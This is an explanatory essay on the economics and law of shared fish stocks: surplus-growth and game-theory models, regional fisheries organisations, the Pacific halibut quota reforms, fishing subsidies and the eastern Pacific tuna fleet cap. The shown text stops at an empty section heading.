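# Fisheries agreements as hard cases of cooperation over a contested resource, and what they suggest for AI

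## Why shared fish stocks set states against one another

Fisheries agreements are treaties and looser arrangements through which states limit how much their fleets take from fish stocks that more than one of them can reach. A stock is a population of one species that breeds and grows largely as a unit, such as the cod of a single sea. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) distinguishes four kinds of shared stock. Transboundary stocks move between the waters of neighbouring coastal states; straddling stocks live partly in coastal waters and partly on the high seas next to them; highly migratory stocks, chiefly tuna, cross whole oceans; and discrete high-seas stocks stay outside every state's waters. *The conservation and management of shared fish stocks* (Munro, Van Houtte and Willmann, 2004) estimates that the four kinds together make up as much as a third of the world's marine catch,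 and concludes that states almost always overfish a shared stock when they manage it without cooperating.

On its face that is puzzling, because no fishing state gains from an empty sea. The explanation begins with the way a stock grows.

### Surplus growth and the maximum sustainable yield

Fish that nobody catches do not multiply without end. They run short of food and room, and the stock settles at a ceiling, the carrying capacity, where deaths cancel out births and growth. Once a fleet has thinned the stock, the survivors eat better, and the stock puts on more weight in a year than it loses. A fleet can take this surplus year after year without shrinking the stock. The Gordon-Schaefer model, which takes its name from the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer, gives the surplus as

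G = rX(1 − X/k)

where X is the stock, k the carrying capacity, and r the yearly rate at which a very small stock would grow.

A hypothetical stock with a carrying capacity of a million tonnes and a growth rate of 0.4 produces a surplus of 36,000 tonnes a year when it stands at 900,000 tonnes. At 500,000 tonnes the surplus is 100,000, and at 100,000 tonnes it is 36,000 again. The peak, which in this model is always at half the carrying capacity, is the maximum sustainable yield. Fleets can therefore take 36,000 tonnes a year from either the large stock or the small one, but boats must search far longer for fish when the stock is small. Fishing at the peak is also risky. If a bad spawning year reduces the stock to 450,000 tonnes and the fleet keeps landing 100,000 a year, the catch exceeds the new surplus of 99,000 and the stock keeps falling.

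### Why open access leaves no profit

The model assumes that a fleet's yearly catch is qEX. Here E is fishing effort, measured for instance in days at sea, and q is the catchability, the fraction of the stock that one day's fishing removes. If effort holds steady, the stock settles where the surplus equals the catch:

X = k(1 − qE/r)

Every added day at sea therefore lowers the stock for everyone. If fish sell at a price p and a day at sea costs c, a day pays for itself only while the stock is above c/(pq). In the example, suppose this break-even stock is 200,000 tonnes.

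A single owner of the whole sea would keep the stock at 600,000 tonnes, where profit peaks, and land 96,000 tonnes a year. That stock is above the level that gives the largest catch, because fish cost less to find when they are plentiful. Under open access, where anyone may fish, the profit draws in more boats. Each newcomer considers what he would earn, but by thinning the stock he mostly reduces other people's catches. Boats keep entering until nobody makes a profit, which happens when the stock falls to 200,000 tonnes. The fleet then fishes twice as much as the single owner would but lands only 64,000 tonnes a year, a third less.

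Economists call the lost profit "rent", meaning the income from a natural resource that is left after paying for boats, fuel and crew. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of the problems described as depletion and overexploitation are really signs that the sea's resources yield no rent.

### What n states keep

Closing the sea to all but a few states helps, though less than one might hope. Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues (2008), in *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, analyse a game in which n states fish one stock, each chooses its effort to maximise its own profit, and the stock has time to settle. A change of units shortens the algebra when all the states have equal costs. Let 1 stand for the open-access level of effort, and measure profit in units of rpk(1 − b)², where b is the break-even stock as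 a fraction of carrying capacity (0.2 in the example). At a total effort of x, the joint profit is then

x(1 − x)

This is zero with no fishing, zero again under open access, and largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

Now let one state fish at effort z while the others together fish at y. It earns z(1 − z − y), and its best choice is z = (1 − y)/2. So if the others cut back, it expands by half of what they gave up. When n identical states all choose in this way, each ends at an effort of 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)². Together they earn n/(n + 1)², and dividing by the best possible 1/4 gives the share that they keep:

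4n/(n + 1)²

In the invented fishery the results run as follows.

| States choosing independently | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Share of best joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 96,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 467,000 | 99,600 | 89% |
| 5 | 333,000 | 88,900 | 56% |
| 10 | 273,000 | 79,300 | 33% |
| Open access | 200,000 | 64,000 | 0% |

The percentages in the last column don't depend on price, cost or growth rate, so they hold for any stock that fits the model. Pintassilgo and colleagues report the same figures as losses of 11.1% for two states of equal cost, 44.4% for five and 66.9% for ten. As the catch column shows, two rivals land slightly more fish than a single owner would. They still earn less because they put in a third more effort, so high landings are poor evidence that states are managing a stock well.

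### Two states and a threat

The table shows the conflict between two states. Each can restrain itself by fishing at 1/4, half of the joint optimum, or defect by fishing at 1/3, the effort each would choose without an agreement. Each cell gives state A's payoff, then state B's.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.104, 0.139 |
| **A defects** | 0.139, 0.104 | 0.111, 0.111 |

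A earns more by defecting whatever B does. If B shows restraint, A earns 0.139 by defecting and 0.125 by showing restraint too. If B defects, A earns 0.111 by defecting and 0.104 by showing restraint. The same holds for B, so both defect and earn less than if both had shown restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which FAO's *The prisoner's dilemma and fisheries* treats as relevant to all four kinds of shared stock.

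But states meet repeatedly. Suppose each promises to show restraint as long as the other does, and to defect forever after the first breach. Suppose also that each values next round's profit at δ times the same profit now, so that at δ = 0.9 a profit of 100 next round is worth 90 now. A state that breaches gains 0.014 once (0.139 − 0.125) and loses 0.014 in every later round (0.125 − 0.111). Discounted to the present, the later losses add up to 0.014 × δ/(1 − δ), which equals the one-time gain when δ = 0.5. If δ is 0.5 or more, the threat of permanent defection is enough to sustain restraint.

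The threshold rises slightly, to 9/17 (about 0.53), if a cheating state chooses its most profitable effort. Against a restrained partner, that effort is 3/8, which earns the cheating state 0.141 and leaves the partner 0.094. For n identical states, the same calculation gives a threshold of (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n), which is 0.64 for five states and 0.75 for ten. A yearly discount rate of 5 to 10% corresponds to a δ of roughly 0.91 to 0.95, so if a round lasts a year, even ten states should be able to sustain cooperation.

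### What the simple model leaves out

The comfortable answer assumes that the fish stock has already settled. In a real sea that takes years, and in the meantime a state that cheats can gain more by fishing down the stock itself than by taking a slightly larger catch each year. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) presents the dynamic version of the game, in which the fish population changes with what both states take. Leaving fish in the water to breed is then a form of saving, but the rival state can catch the fish left behind.

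Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, added threats to a game with a changing stock. His N identical states leave a large stock behind each season. A cheat can fish it down to the break-even level in one go, after which the others keep it there as punishment. Restraint holds as long as

N < δ/(1 − δ) × (π₀ − π*)/π_d

where π₀ is the joint yearly profit under restraint, π* the joint yearly profit during the punishment, and π_d the one-time profit from fishing the stock down. The cheat pockets the whole of π_d and bears only one part in N of the later loss, so every added state makes cheating more tempting. In one of Hannesson's examples, a slow-growing stock that is cheap to fish, restraint holds for at most 2 states at δ = 0.90, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. Faster growth or higher costs of fishing roughly double those numbers. That is a far tighter limit than the steady-state model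 gives, and it seems the more realistic of the two. Hannesson also found a kinder case. Where each state fishes only in its own waters and the fish spread out again between seasons, self-enforcing restraint becomes more likely.

Neither model accounts for hidden catches. Hannesson assumed that the others detect a breach after one period, but a crew can land fish unreported in a distant port, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter a breach that nobody will detect. The models also leave out bad years. When few young fish survive, catches fall just as they would if a partner were cheating, and a government that can't tell which has happened risks punishing a partner that kept to the agreement or excusing one that broke it. Stocks also move, and if one shifts towards a state's coast, the share that state accepted ten years earlier starts to seem too small.

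Punishing a breach also hurts the punishers. All sides would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again, so a state that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied this problem in Levhari and Mirman's fishery model and looked for agreements that would survive the chance to renegotiate. Hannesson's calculation eases the problem somewhat, because the punishment only has to last long enough to make the breach a loss, rather than forever.

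### Malign and benign problems

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian scholar of international cooperation, calls a problem benign when states want compatible outcomes and mainly need to coordinate, and malign when what is best for each state differs systematically from what is best for all. The codebook of the Oslo/Seattle Project (1996), a comparative study of international regimes, turns this distinction into a four-step scale: predominantly benign; mixed; moderately malign, where states mainly harm one another through side effects; and strongly malign, where they also compete to a significant degree. The project's researchers later applied the codebook to several fisheries.

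Some features of fishing make cooperation easier. Every fleet depends on the stock's survival, and every fleet both contributes to its depletion and suffers from it. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, in *Intergovernmental Institutions*, observe that states in that position negotiate more easily than an upstream polluter and its downstream victims. They add that problems among few states are easier to solve than global ones. If the only question were whether there should be cod in twenty years, fisheries ministers would agree quickly.

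The malign side of the problem appears when states negotiate shares, because once they have fixed the total catch, each extra tonne for one state is a tonne less for the others. A healthier stock gives them more to divide but does not remove the rivalry. Asymmetry between states, which the codebook records separately from malignity, adds to the difficulty. Some states have the fish off their own coasts while others send fleets across an ocean, and only some have cheap, modern boats.

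Models differ on whether cost differences between states help or hurt cooperation. In Hannesson's game, a single low-cost state can fish the stock down to where its rivals lose money, and then have the rest to itself. Even a modest cost advantage cuts the number of states that can sustain restraint to not much more than two. But Pintassilgo and colleagues find that the prospects of a stable agreement improve as costs differ more. The results differ because of side payments. In Pintassilgo and colleagues' model, the lowest-cost fleet does all the fishing for the members and they share the proceeds, so a wide gap in costs means a large saving to share. Hannesson assumed that no such payments were possible, and without them a high-cost state has much less reason to stop fishing. The fur seal treaty of 1911 is a precedent for such payments. Mitchell and colleagues recount that under it Russia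 and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop their seal harvests completely.

### The law of shared stocks

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) gives each coastal state an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) reaching up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The coastal state decides who may fish there and sets the total allowable catch (TAC), the most that may be caught from a stock in a year or season. The high seas lie beyond these zones. Any state may let its ships fish there, but it must cooperate with other states to conserve the stocks. A ship on the high seas is primarily under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the state that registers it and with which it must have a "genuine link".

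The zones gave many stocks a single manager, but they did little for fish that cross their boundaries. The convention requires states that share a stock between their EEZs to seek agreement on conserving it, without setting each state's share. FAO describes the provisions that directly address transboundary stocks as limited. Straddling stocks fared even worse. Fleets overexploited them heavily in the decade after 1982, according to Pintassilgo and colleagues.

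States responded with the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which entered into force on 11 December 2001 (United Nations, 2024). It assigns the management of straddling and highly migratory stocks to regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs), treaty bodies that each cover a region or a group of species. Any state with a "real interest" in a fishery can join its RFMO. Under the Agreement, only members and states that agree to apply the RFMO's rules may fish the stocks it manages. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a state that stays out of both the Agreement and the RFMO keeps its general freedom to fish on the high seas.

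*Follow the Leader*, a review of how these bodies perform, counted 16 RFMOs with the power to adopt binding measures. Most follow a similar yearly routine. Governments report what their fleets caught. Scientists, either from the organisation's own committee or from an outside body, use these reports and any available surveys to estimate the stock and advise how much the fleets can safely take. Delegates of the member governments then meet as a commission and set the TAC, which need not follow the advice. Some commissions require consensus, while others allow a qualified majority to decide, often with a right for outvoted members to exempt themselves. The commission may also divide the TAC into national quotas. Each government shares out its own quota among its vessels and polices them itself, since the RFMO has no patrol boats.

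Dividing the total allowable catch (TAC) is the hard part. States with long-established fleets want shares based on past catches, while coastal states want shares based on how much of the stock lives in their waters. Developing states object that using past catches rewards whoever could afford boats first. *Info paper on terminologies used in fisheries allocation discussions* (2022), from ANCORS, an Australian centre for ocean law and policy, notes that international law gives very little guidance on which of these principles should count or how to weigh them.

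Better data would not settle the matter either, because states can agree on the numbers and still disagree about how to divide the gains. The lecture slides *Cooperative and coalition games* describe a stock that is worth 10,000 to three countries acting together and 1,200, 800 and 500 to them acting separately. Pairs would earn 6,000 (countries 1 and 2), 5,000 (1 and 3) or 3,000 (2 and 3). The slides name two common rules for a fair division. The Nash bargaining solution splits the gain from cooperation equally, which gives the countries 3,700, 3,300 and 3,000. The Shapley value gives each country what it adds, on average, to every group it might join, which comes to 4,350, 3,150 and 2,500. Country 1 would therefore prefer the Shapley value, while the other two would prefer the equal split.

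### The new entrant

A newcomer with a legal claim can upset any division of the catch that states reach. The fish may have moved into the newcomer's EEZ, as several governments have argued over Northeast Atlantic mackerel, or a distant-water fleet may assert a real interest in a high-seas stock. The Fish Stocks Agreement lists considerations for deciding a new member's share, including the state of the stock, existing fishing patterns and the needs of coastal communities, but it does not rank them. Any allocation to the newcomer must either reduce existing members' quotas or increase the total catch.

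In the two-state game, two states that restrain their fishing earn 0.125 each. Suppose a third state arrives with identical boats. If it stays outside the agreement and competes with the pair as one fleet against another, it earns 0.111, while the pair splits 0.111 and each member gets 0.056. If it joins on equal terms, all three earn 0.083, so it does better outside. The original two could give it 0.111 to join and keep 0.069 each, which is more than the 0.056 they would get if it stayed out. But then either of them could also earn 0.111 by leaving, if the other two stayed together. Giving all three states 0.111 would take 0.333, and the fishery yields at most 0.25.

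With identical states, full cooperation is stable only when there are two of them. This result assumes that if one state leaves, the others will keep limiting their fishing together. If all three went back to fishing alone, each would earn 0.063, and fear of that may keep some agreements in place. Before 1995, however, outsiders had little to fear. FAO describes attempts in that period to manage straddling and highly migratory stocks as plagued by free riding by non-participants.

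Pintassilgo and colleagues tested how much this result weakens when states' costs differ. They drew the states' costs at random 50,000 times for each number of states and checked whether any division of the profit would keep every state in an RFMO that had to admit any state wanting to join. Such a division existed in 78% of draws with three states, 35% with four, 10% with five and 2% with six. On average, the stable organisations captured 87% of the possible gain from cooperation with three states, 30% with five and 3% with ten. The costs were not estimated from real fleets, and real organisations rarely share profits as neatly as the model assumes, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. States become less likely to achieve the gain from cooperating as their number grows, even though the gain itself gets larger. Pintassilgo and colleagues attribute the problem to members'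 inability to keep outsiders out of the fishery, and they call the outlook for RFMOs "bleak" if states prove unable to suppress unregulated fishing.

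## Pacific halibut and individual catch quotas

The Pacific halibut fishery never had much trouble with outsiders. The fish live mostly off British Columbia and Alaska, so only Canada and the United States had to agree on a catch limit, and from 1977 each claimed a 200-mile zone from which it could exclude foreign boats. Their fleets still fell into a race to fish, in which each boat rushed to catch as much as it could before the fleet reached its shared limit and managers closed the season.

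### A limit on the catch but not on the fleet

Halibut take about eight years to reach catchable size, so a depleted stock recovers slowly. Commercial fishing began in the late 1880s, and by the First World War the catches showed clear signs of overfishing. The industry itself urged the Canadian and US governments to act, and in 1923 they signed the convention that created what became the International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC), which monitors the stock and sets the catch limits. Munro reports in *The Effect of Introducing Individual Harvest Quotas Upon Fleet Capacity* that economists generally agree the commission conserved the stock reasonably well until about 1980, but nobody controlled the number of boats.

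When boats share one catch limit, a crew owns a fish only once it is on deck, so a faster boat takes a larger share of the total without adding to it. Munro's model of this problem can be shown with invented figures. Suppose that the catches allowed over the years are worth $100 million today after fuel and wages, that 50 boats could take them, and that each boat costs $500,000. Fifty boats cost $25 million and leave a profit of $75 million. But each boat earns $2 million on an outlay of $500,000, so others join until there are 200 boats. The fleet has then cost $100 million and the profit is gone. This is the loss of rent that Gordon described, except that here the limit protects the fish and the money goes into surplus boats.

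Canada tried to stop the growth in 1979 by issuing only 435 licences. In 1980, 333 boats took 5.7 million pounds in a 65-day season. In 1990, 435 boats took 8.6 million pounds in six days. The fleet had grown by less than a third but was catching sixteen times as much per open day. That figure partly reflects the shorter season, since few crews fish every day of a long one, and halibut had also become more plentiful. Much of the rest of the increase came from better gear, such as hooks that clip onto the line and machines that bait them. A cap on licences does not prevent effort creep, the fisheries managers' term for the rise in what a vessel can catch per day as technology and skill improve.

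Alaska had no cap on the number of halibut boats. The boats there use longlines, anchored lines with many baited hooks, which are cheap enough that owners put them on skiffs and pleasure boats. Hartley and Fina, in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas*, count 4,206 owners active in 1990. Some had joined because they expected the government to restrict entry soon and to favour people with a record of fishing. By the early 1990s the season in many areas had shrunk to openings of 24 hours. Most boats also fished for salmon, crab or other species during the rest of the year, and halibut brought in less than a quarter of the average owner's fishing income.

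### What the race cost

Crews set more line than they could haul in a day so they would never run out of work. When fishing was good, hauling took longer and they could not finish before the closure. After the closure, the law forbade a boat with fish on board to retrieve its gear, so crews abandoned the remaining lines, which went on catching fish. Hartley and Fina cite an estimate that in 1990 the Alaskan fleet lost $2 million worth of gear and that at least 2 million pounds of halibut died on it. The estimate assumes that lost hooks caught fish at the same rate as the others. The commission's biologists allowed for these deaths when they set the catch limits, so the waste reduced the fishermen's catch.

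Managers fixed the opening dates well in advance, regardless of the weather. A skipper who sat out a storm could lose much of the year's halibut income. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a member of the commission who had not been fishing that day recalled a storm, in 1987 as he remembered it, in which the fleet lost nine boats and three people died. In Alaska, rescuers carried out an average of 28 missions a year from 1992 to 1994 in the fisheries for halibut and sablefish, a deep-water species that many of the same boats catch.

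A year's supply of fish also arrived at the docks within days. Processors in British Columbia had to freeze about 60% of it, and only a few large companies had the freezers. Crews with a full hold and nowhere else to go took the price on offer. The total limit was hard to keep even in a short season, because a fleet that lands more than a million pounds a day can overshoot before anyone has added up the landings. The IPHC tried to prevent this by, among other measures, limiting how much a vessel could take in a fishing period (IPHC 1993).

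### How an individual quota works

Both countries chose catch shares as the remedy. A catch share gives a vessel, firm or community the right to a fixed part of the total allowable catch. Economists call it an individual transferable quota when the holder can sell it. British Columbia introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1991 and Alaska in 1995. The Alaskan scheme, which also covers sablefish, has four steps.

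The commission still begins by setting a catch limit for each area. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, the regional body that designs the rules for federal waters off Alaska, made the initial allocation of shares only once. It gave them to everyone who had owned or leased a vessel that landed halibut between 1988 and 1990. The size of each holding depended on the recipient's best five years of catches between 1984 and 1990. Catches after 1990 did not count, so nobody could gain a larger share by racing while the council debated the plan.

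A holder's quota for the year is

quota in pounds = area limit × (holder's shares / all shares in the area)

In 2016, one part of the Gulf of Alaska had about 184.9 million shares, or 25.2 for each pound of that year's catch limit. A person with 100,000 shares could therefore land 3,968 pounds, and this quota would double if the limit doubled.

The third step is to let owners sell their shares. An owner with low costs will pay more for a share than it is worth to an owner with high costs, so the high-cost owner can sell and leave the fishery. Munro points out that without this step quotas can at best stop a fleet from growing, since owners who can't sell their shares have no reason to give up their boats.

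Finally, a quota system needs someone to weigh the catch. Alaskan skippers must give six hours' notice by radio before landing, and they may sell only to registered buyers, who report the weight and price of each delivery. If a skipper exceeds his quota by up to 10%, the government deducts the excess from next year's quota. Beyond that, he faces penalties, including confiscation. Enforcement officers boarded 26% of the vessels in 1999 and found about 95% of those in compliance.

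A crew with a quota gains nothing by fishing fast. It can wait for good weather or a better price and set only as much line as it needs. Hartley and Fina report that skippers began to tell one another where the fish were, because another boat's catch no longer reduced their own.

Landing checks don't detect fish discarded at sea, however. Large halibut often fetch more per pound, so a quota holder has some reason to throw back less valuable fish and save quota for more valuable ones, a practice called high-grading. The law forbids Alaskan crews to discard halibut of 32 inches or more, but observers did not cover these boats before 2013, and nobody knows how often crews broke the rule.

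### British Columbia and Alaska after the change

The table compares the fisheries before and after the introduction of quotas, with figures from Munro, Hartley and Fina, and the council's later review.

| | British Columbia before | British Columbia after | Alaska before | Alaska after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 6 days (1990) | 245 days (1998) | 24-hour openings in many areas | 245 days (1999) |
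| Active vessels | 435 (1990) | 288 (1998) | 3,450 (1994) | 1,613 (1999) |
| Share sold fresh | about 40% | over 90% | 20% (1992–94) | 48% (average, 1995–2014) |

The season lengthened immediately in both Canada and Alaska, but the fleets shrank at different speeds, apparently because the rules on transferring quota differed. In 1991 and 1992 Canada banned almost all trade in halibut quota, for fear that a few owners would buy it up, and the number of boats hardly changed. It allowed limited leasing from 1993, and the fleet fell from 431 boats to 351 in a year. By 1996 owners were leasing out 44% of the quota. In Alaska, where owners could sell quota from the start, more than a third of the boats stopped fishing for halibut in the first year. It is less clear what happened to the boats that left, and some may have moved to other fisheries where boats still raced for the catch.

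Alaskan fishermen received an average of $1.38 a pound in the three years before the change to individual quotas and $1.91 in the four years after it. Quotas explain only part of the rise. The catch was unusually small in 1995 and 1996, which would have raised the price anyway. In 1998, with a large catch and an economic crisis in Asia, the price fell to $1.27. The shift to fresh fish is better evidence than the price rise that crews were landing a more valuable product.

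Boats now leave less gear in the sea. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016), lost lines killed between 0.77 and 3.27 million pounds of halibut a year in the decade before quotas, and between 0.04 and 0.28 million afterwards. Landings also stayed within the limit every year, which they had not always done before. Rescue missions fell from 28 a year to between 7 and 10 in the late 1990s. But fishing remained dangerous, and 15 people died in the halibut and sablefish fleet between 2001 and 2015.

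### Who gained and who lost

American law at the time barred the government from charging for the initial shares, so the council gave these valuable shares away. To limit each owner's windfall, it divided them among 4,816 vessel owners, more than had fished in any single year. Many received shares too small to cover the cost of a fishing trip.

The council also feared that companies and absentee investors would take over the fishery, so it capped holdings, at 0.5% of all shares in most of the Gulf of Alaska, and prevented large boats from buying up the quota of small ones. Most later buyers must have worked at least 150 days in a fishing crew and be on board when the boat catches their fish. These rules kept ownership broad, and 3,649 holders remained in 1999. But the average boat made fewer than five halibut trips a year, and Hartley and Fina estimate that a fleet fishing full time could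 be a fifth of the size. They consider the larger fleet a policy choice rather than a defect. The council's review cites an estimate that the restrictions on trade reduced the value of the halibut fishery by about $117 million over the life of the programme.

Crew members got no shares, partly because no official records showed who had worked on which boat. Hartley and Fina estimate that the number of halibut crew fell from 10,500 in 1994 to 3,200 in 1999, while average yearly pay from halibut rose from $1,095 to $2,512 per person. Both estimates rest on assumed crew sizes and pay rates, but the direction is plausible. The council's review also concludes that thousands of jobs probably disappeared and that the remaining ones became safer and better paid. Young people who want to own quota must now buy it, although an earlier generation received it for free.

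Big processors lost too, because their freezers were worth less and crews could choose among buyers. In British Columbia, they had been among the most bitter opponents of the plan. By the time of the council's review, 90% of the companies that processed Alaskan halibut before quotas had left the business, although 120 new ones entered in the first year.

Small coastal villages also lost quota. The council had set aside part of the catch for communities in western Alaska from the beginning, as community quotas. In 2004 it let 42 small communities on the Gulf of Alaska form non-profit organisations to buy quota and lease it to residents, but it gave them no money for the purchases. Rural communities as a whole kept their share of the halibut quota held by Alaskans, but among them quota moved from remote villages to places with an airport, from which fresh fish can reach the market.

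The Native Village of Eyak, an Alaskan tribe, was still contesting the first allocation in 2016. It asked for about 0.8% of the shares in one area, arguing that it had fished halibut commercially for longer than anyone who had received shares. An appeals court had already rejected a related claim by Eyak and four other tribes to fishing rights in these waters. The judges accepted that the tribes had long used the area, but found that they had never been able to keep others out.

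### Do catch shares save fish?

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, analysed data on more than 11,000 fisheries around the world from 1950 to 2003. Fisheries with catch shares were half as likely to have collapsed by 2003 as those without, and the longer a fishery had used them, the better its condition. Costello told Pacific Standard, in *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He’ll Fish Forever*, that catch shares "actually prevent collapse".

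That is a strong causal claim to draw from fisheries that governments picked themselves. A government is more likely to introduce catch shares where it already counts the catch, controls its fleet and has fish worth sharing out, and all of these make collapse less likely even without catch shares. The commission had kept the halibut stock in fair condition for decades before the quotas, for example, so the stock's survival to 2003 is little evidence of their effect. According to the council's review, biologists found no direct link between the Alaskan programme and the abundance of halibut.

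The evidence on the race to fish is better. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, studied 39 American fisheries, including Pacific halibut, and compared those that adopted catch shares with control fisheries that did not. The controls help separate the effect of catch shares from that of prices, weather and fuel costs, which can change the timing of fishing in both groups. Catch shares lengthened the season on average, though not everywhere. Crews that caught several species sometimes rushed the less valuable ones to leave more time for the rest. A longer season brings the gains in safety and quality seen in halibut, but season length does not measure how many fish are left.

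### The halibut stock in 2026

Alaska's commercial halibut limit fell from 58.4 million pounds in 1999 to 16 million in 2014, while the quota system was fully in effect. The coastwide stock then shrank by another 34% between 2016 and 2024 and grew by 8% by the start of 2026, according to IPHC's *A Compendium of Published Meeting Documents* (2026). Few young fish have been joining the stock, and halibut weigh less for their age than they used to. IPHC's *Data overview and stock assessment for Pacific halibut* (2026) nevertheless puts the spawning stock above 30% of the level expected without fishing, and finds that recent catches are about what the stock can replace. Boats no longer catch their full limit. By early December 2025 they had landed 16.7 million pounds, 80% of the commercial limit, as National Fisherman reported in *Pacific halibut catches declined this year* (2025).

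A quota holder can't protect himself against this by fishing less, because he owns a percentage of a limit that somebody else sets. But he has a reason to accept a lower limit now, since his share of any recovery is secure. That security is weaker between the two countries. The commission reduced the total by 1.3% for 2026 (IPHC 2026). National Fisherman's *Sanctions threats loom as IPHC sets historic low 2026 halibut harvest* describes Canadian resentment at taking a cut that other areas did not match, and a long-standing complaint among American fishermen that Canada gets too much of the coastwide quota.

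### The power to exclude and to check

Canada could not have run its quota scheme while American boats fished for halibut off British Columbia. After the two countries extended their fishing zones, they signed a protocol that ended this fishing and allowed Canada to regulate its own fleet, provided it followed the commission's conservation rules. A share of the Canadian catch became worth owning only then, because nobody will pay for a share if a newcomer can take the same fish without one.

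Exclusion alone was not enough, as the six-day season of 1990 showed. The authorities also had to know what each boat landed, because a quota doesn't limit a crew that can sell unrecorded fish. Long seasons made monitoring harder, because officers who once had only to enforce a closing time now had to track thousands of separate limits for eight months. In Alaska, quota holders have paid for the extra management and enforcement since 2000 through a fee on their landings, which reached its legal maximum of 3% in 2015. Both governments could monitor and enforce quotas because they licensed the boats and had authority over the ports where the boats landed. A fisheries commission on the high seas can't revoke a ship's licence and has no ports of its own where it can weigh the catch.

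## Overcapacity and the WTO agreement on fisheries subsidies

Halibut boat owners could leave the fishery because they had quota to sell. In most shared fisheries, an owner has nothing to sell except the boat, and a steel boat lasts for decades. A fleet has overcapacity when it can catch far more than the stock or the legal limit allows. Surplus boats waste money, as they did in the race for halibut, and give owners and governments a reason to want a higher limit.

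### Why surplus boats press for higher limits

A hypothetical trawler has loan payments of $1 million a year. Its quota is 2,000 tonnes, fish sell for $2,000 a tonne, and fuel and wages come to $1,500 a tonne. That leaves $1 million, just enough to cover the loan payments. If the quota is cut by 20% on scientists' advice, the trawler lands 1,600 tonnes and falls $200,000 short. The owner can't get his money back by selling, because a trawler is of little use for anything but fishing and its price falls with the quota. Tying it up would leave him worse off, since every tonne he lands still brings in $500 more than it costs to catch. If he goes bankrupt, the bank sells the boat cheaply to someone with smaller debts, who keeps fishing with it.

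So the owner asks his government to resist the cut, and the crew, the bank and the processing plant in his home port have reason to join him. They would lose income this year, while the larger catches from a recovered stock would come years later and go partly to other countries. A fisheries minister who faces those voters will find it hard to accept the scientists' figure, and the other ministers in the negotiations may have fleets in the same position. The pressure continues for as long as the boats remain in service, as it did with the Mediterranean bluefin tuna fleet.

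Governments add to the problem when they subsidize boats and fuel. In the hypothetical open-access fishery, boats keep entering until the stock falls to its break-even level of 200,000 tonnes. A subsidy that covers a quarter of the cost of each day at sea lowers that level to 150,000 tonnes. The fleet then fishes about 6% more but lands 51,000 tonnes a year instead of 64,000, a drop of about a fifth. Even with the subsidy, the boats make no profit. A single state may still gain from subsidizing its fleet, because the fleet takes fish that others would have caught and builds up the record of past catches on which commissions often base national quotas.

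### What governments pay

The most widely cited estimate, from *Updated estimates and analysis of global fisheries subsidies* (Mallory, Sumaila and colleagues, 2019), puts the world total for 2018 at $35.4 billion, of which $22.2 billion added to fishing capacity. China, the European Union, the United States, South Korea and Japan accounted for 58% of the total. An earlier estimate for 2009 was $41.4 billion in the same dollars, but the researchers warn against comparing the two directly because the methods had changed. They do find that the capacity-enhancing part, fuel support above all, had grown as a share of the total.

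*Government Support to Fisheries*, an article from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, cites a newer and much lower total of $10.7 billion a year for 2020–22. The figure comes from a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and covers 41 countries and territories with about 70% of the world's fishing. The database also leaves out most fuel support that isn't specific to fishing, such as a tax exemption shared with other industries, because few governments report it. The gap between the two totals is therefore not evidence that subsidies fell by two-thirds.

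According to the OECD paper *The sustainability impact of government support to fisheries*, support with a high risk of encouraging unsustainable fishing, such as funding for fuel or new vessels, fell by 57% between 2010–12 and 2020–22. Moderate-risk support, which includes payments that top up fishers' incomes, grew by 77%. The two categories together still made up 65% of total support.

These labels describe the worst case. The OECD argues that a fuel subsidy does little harm to a stock if officials enforce a sound catch limit, or if the stock could sustain more fishing. But only 11.8% of the world's stocks were underfished by 2021. The argument also depends on the limit staying fixed, and the owners of subsidised boats will lobby to raise it.

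### A cap on tuna boats in the eastern Pacific

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), the RFMO for tuna in the eastern Pacific, tried to limit the fleet itself. In June 2002 it closed its register of purse seiners, boats that encircle a school of tuna with a net and draw the bottom shut. It measured the fleet by well volume, the capacity of the refrigerated tanks that hold a boat's catch. A US federal rule on Justia (2011) gives the target for the whole fleet as 158,000 cubic metres. Each member received a limit based on its past fishing, and a new boat could enter only if it replaced one that left the register.

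The register didn't shrink the fleet to its target. In June 2005 the commission adopted a further plan that, according to IATTC's *Implementation of Resolution C-02-03*, would require cutting the purse-seine capacity of the time. Instead the fleet's potential capacity, roughly the volume that members could use under the rules, rose by about 18,301 cubic metres, more than a tenth of the target, according to a later IATTC progress report, *Aplicación de la Resolución C-02-03*. The resolution allowed members to add certain vessels, replace sunken ones and reactivate idle ones. In 2011 the commission granted Peru another 5,000 cubic metres. It had also added several boats that delegations said they had forgotten to list in 2002. The 18,301 figure excludes volume set aside in a footnote to the resolution, which at least one country had already claimed.

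National limits also made flags valuable. Members disagreed over when a boat that changed its flag should count toward its new country's total instead of its old one's, and the commission's staff had to decide how to record boats during the transfer. In 2010, the United States proposed raising its fleet limit. NMFS (2010), the US fisheries agency, said the change would bring American rules closer to the commission's resolution and remove constraints on the industry's development.

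The register may have slowed the fleet's growth. But tank volume is only one of the things that determine a boat's catch. Effort creep continues even when volume is fixed, because a crew that finds tuna faster can fill the same tanks more often.

### Paying owners to leave

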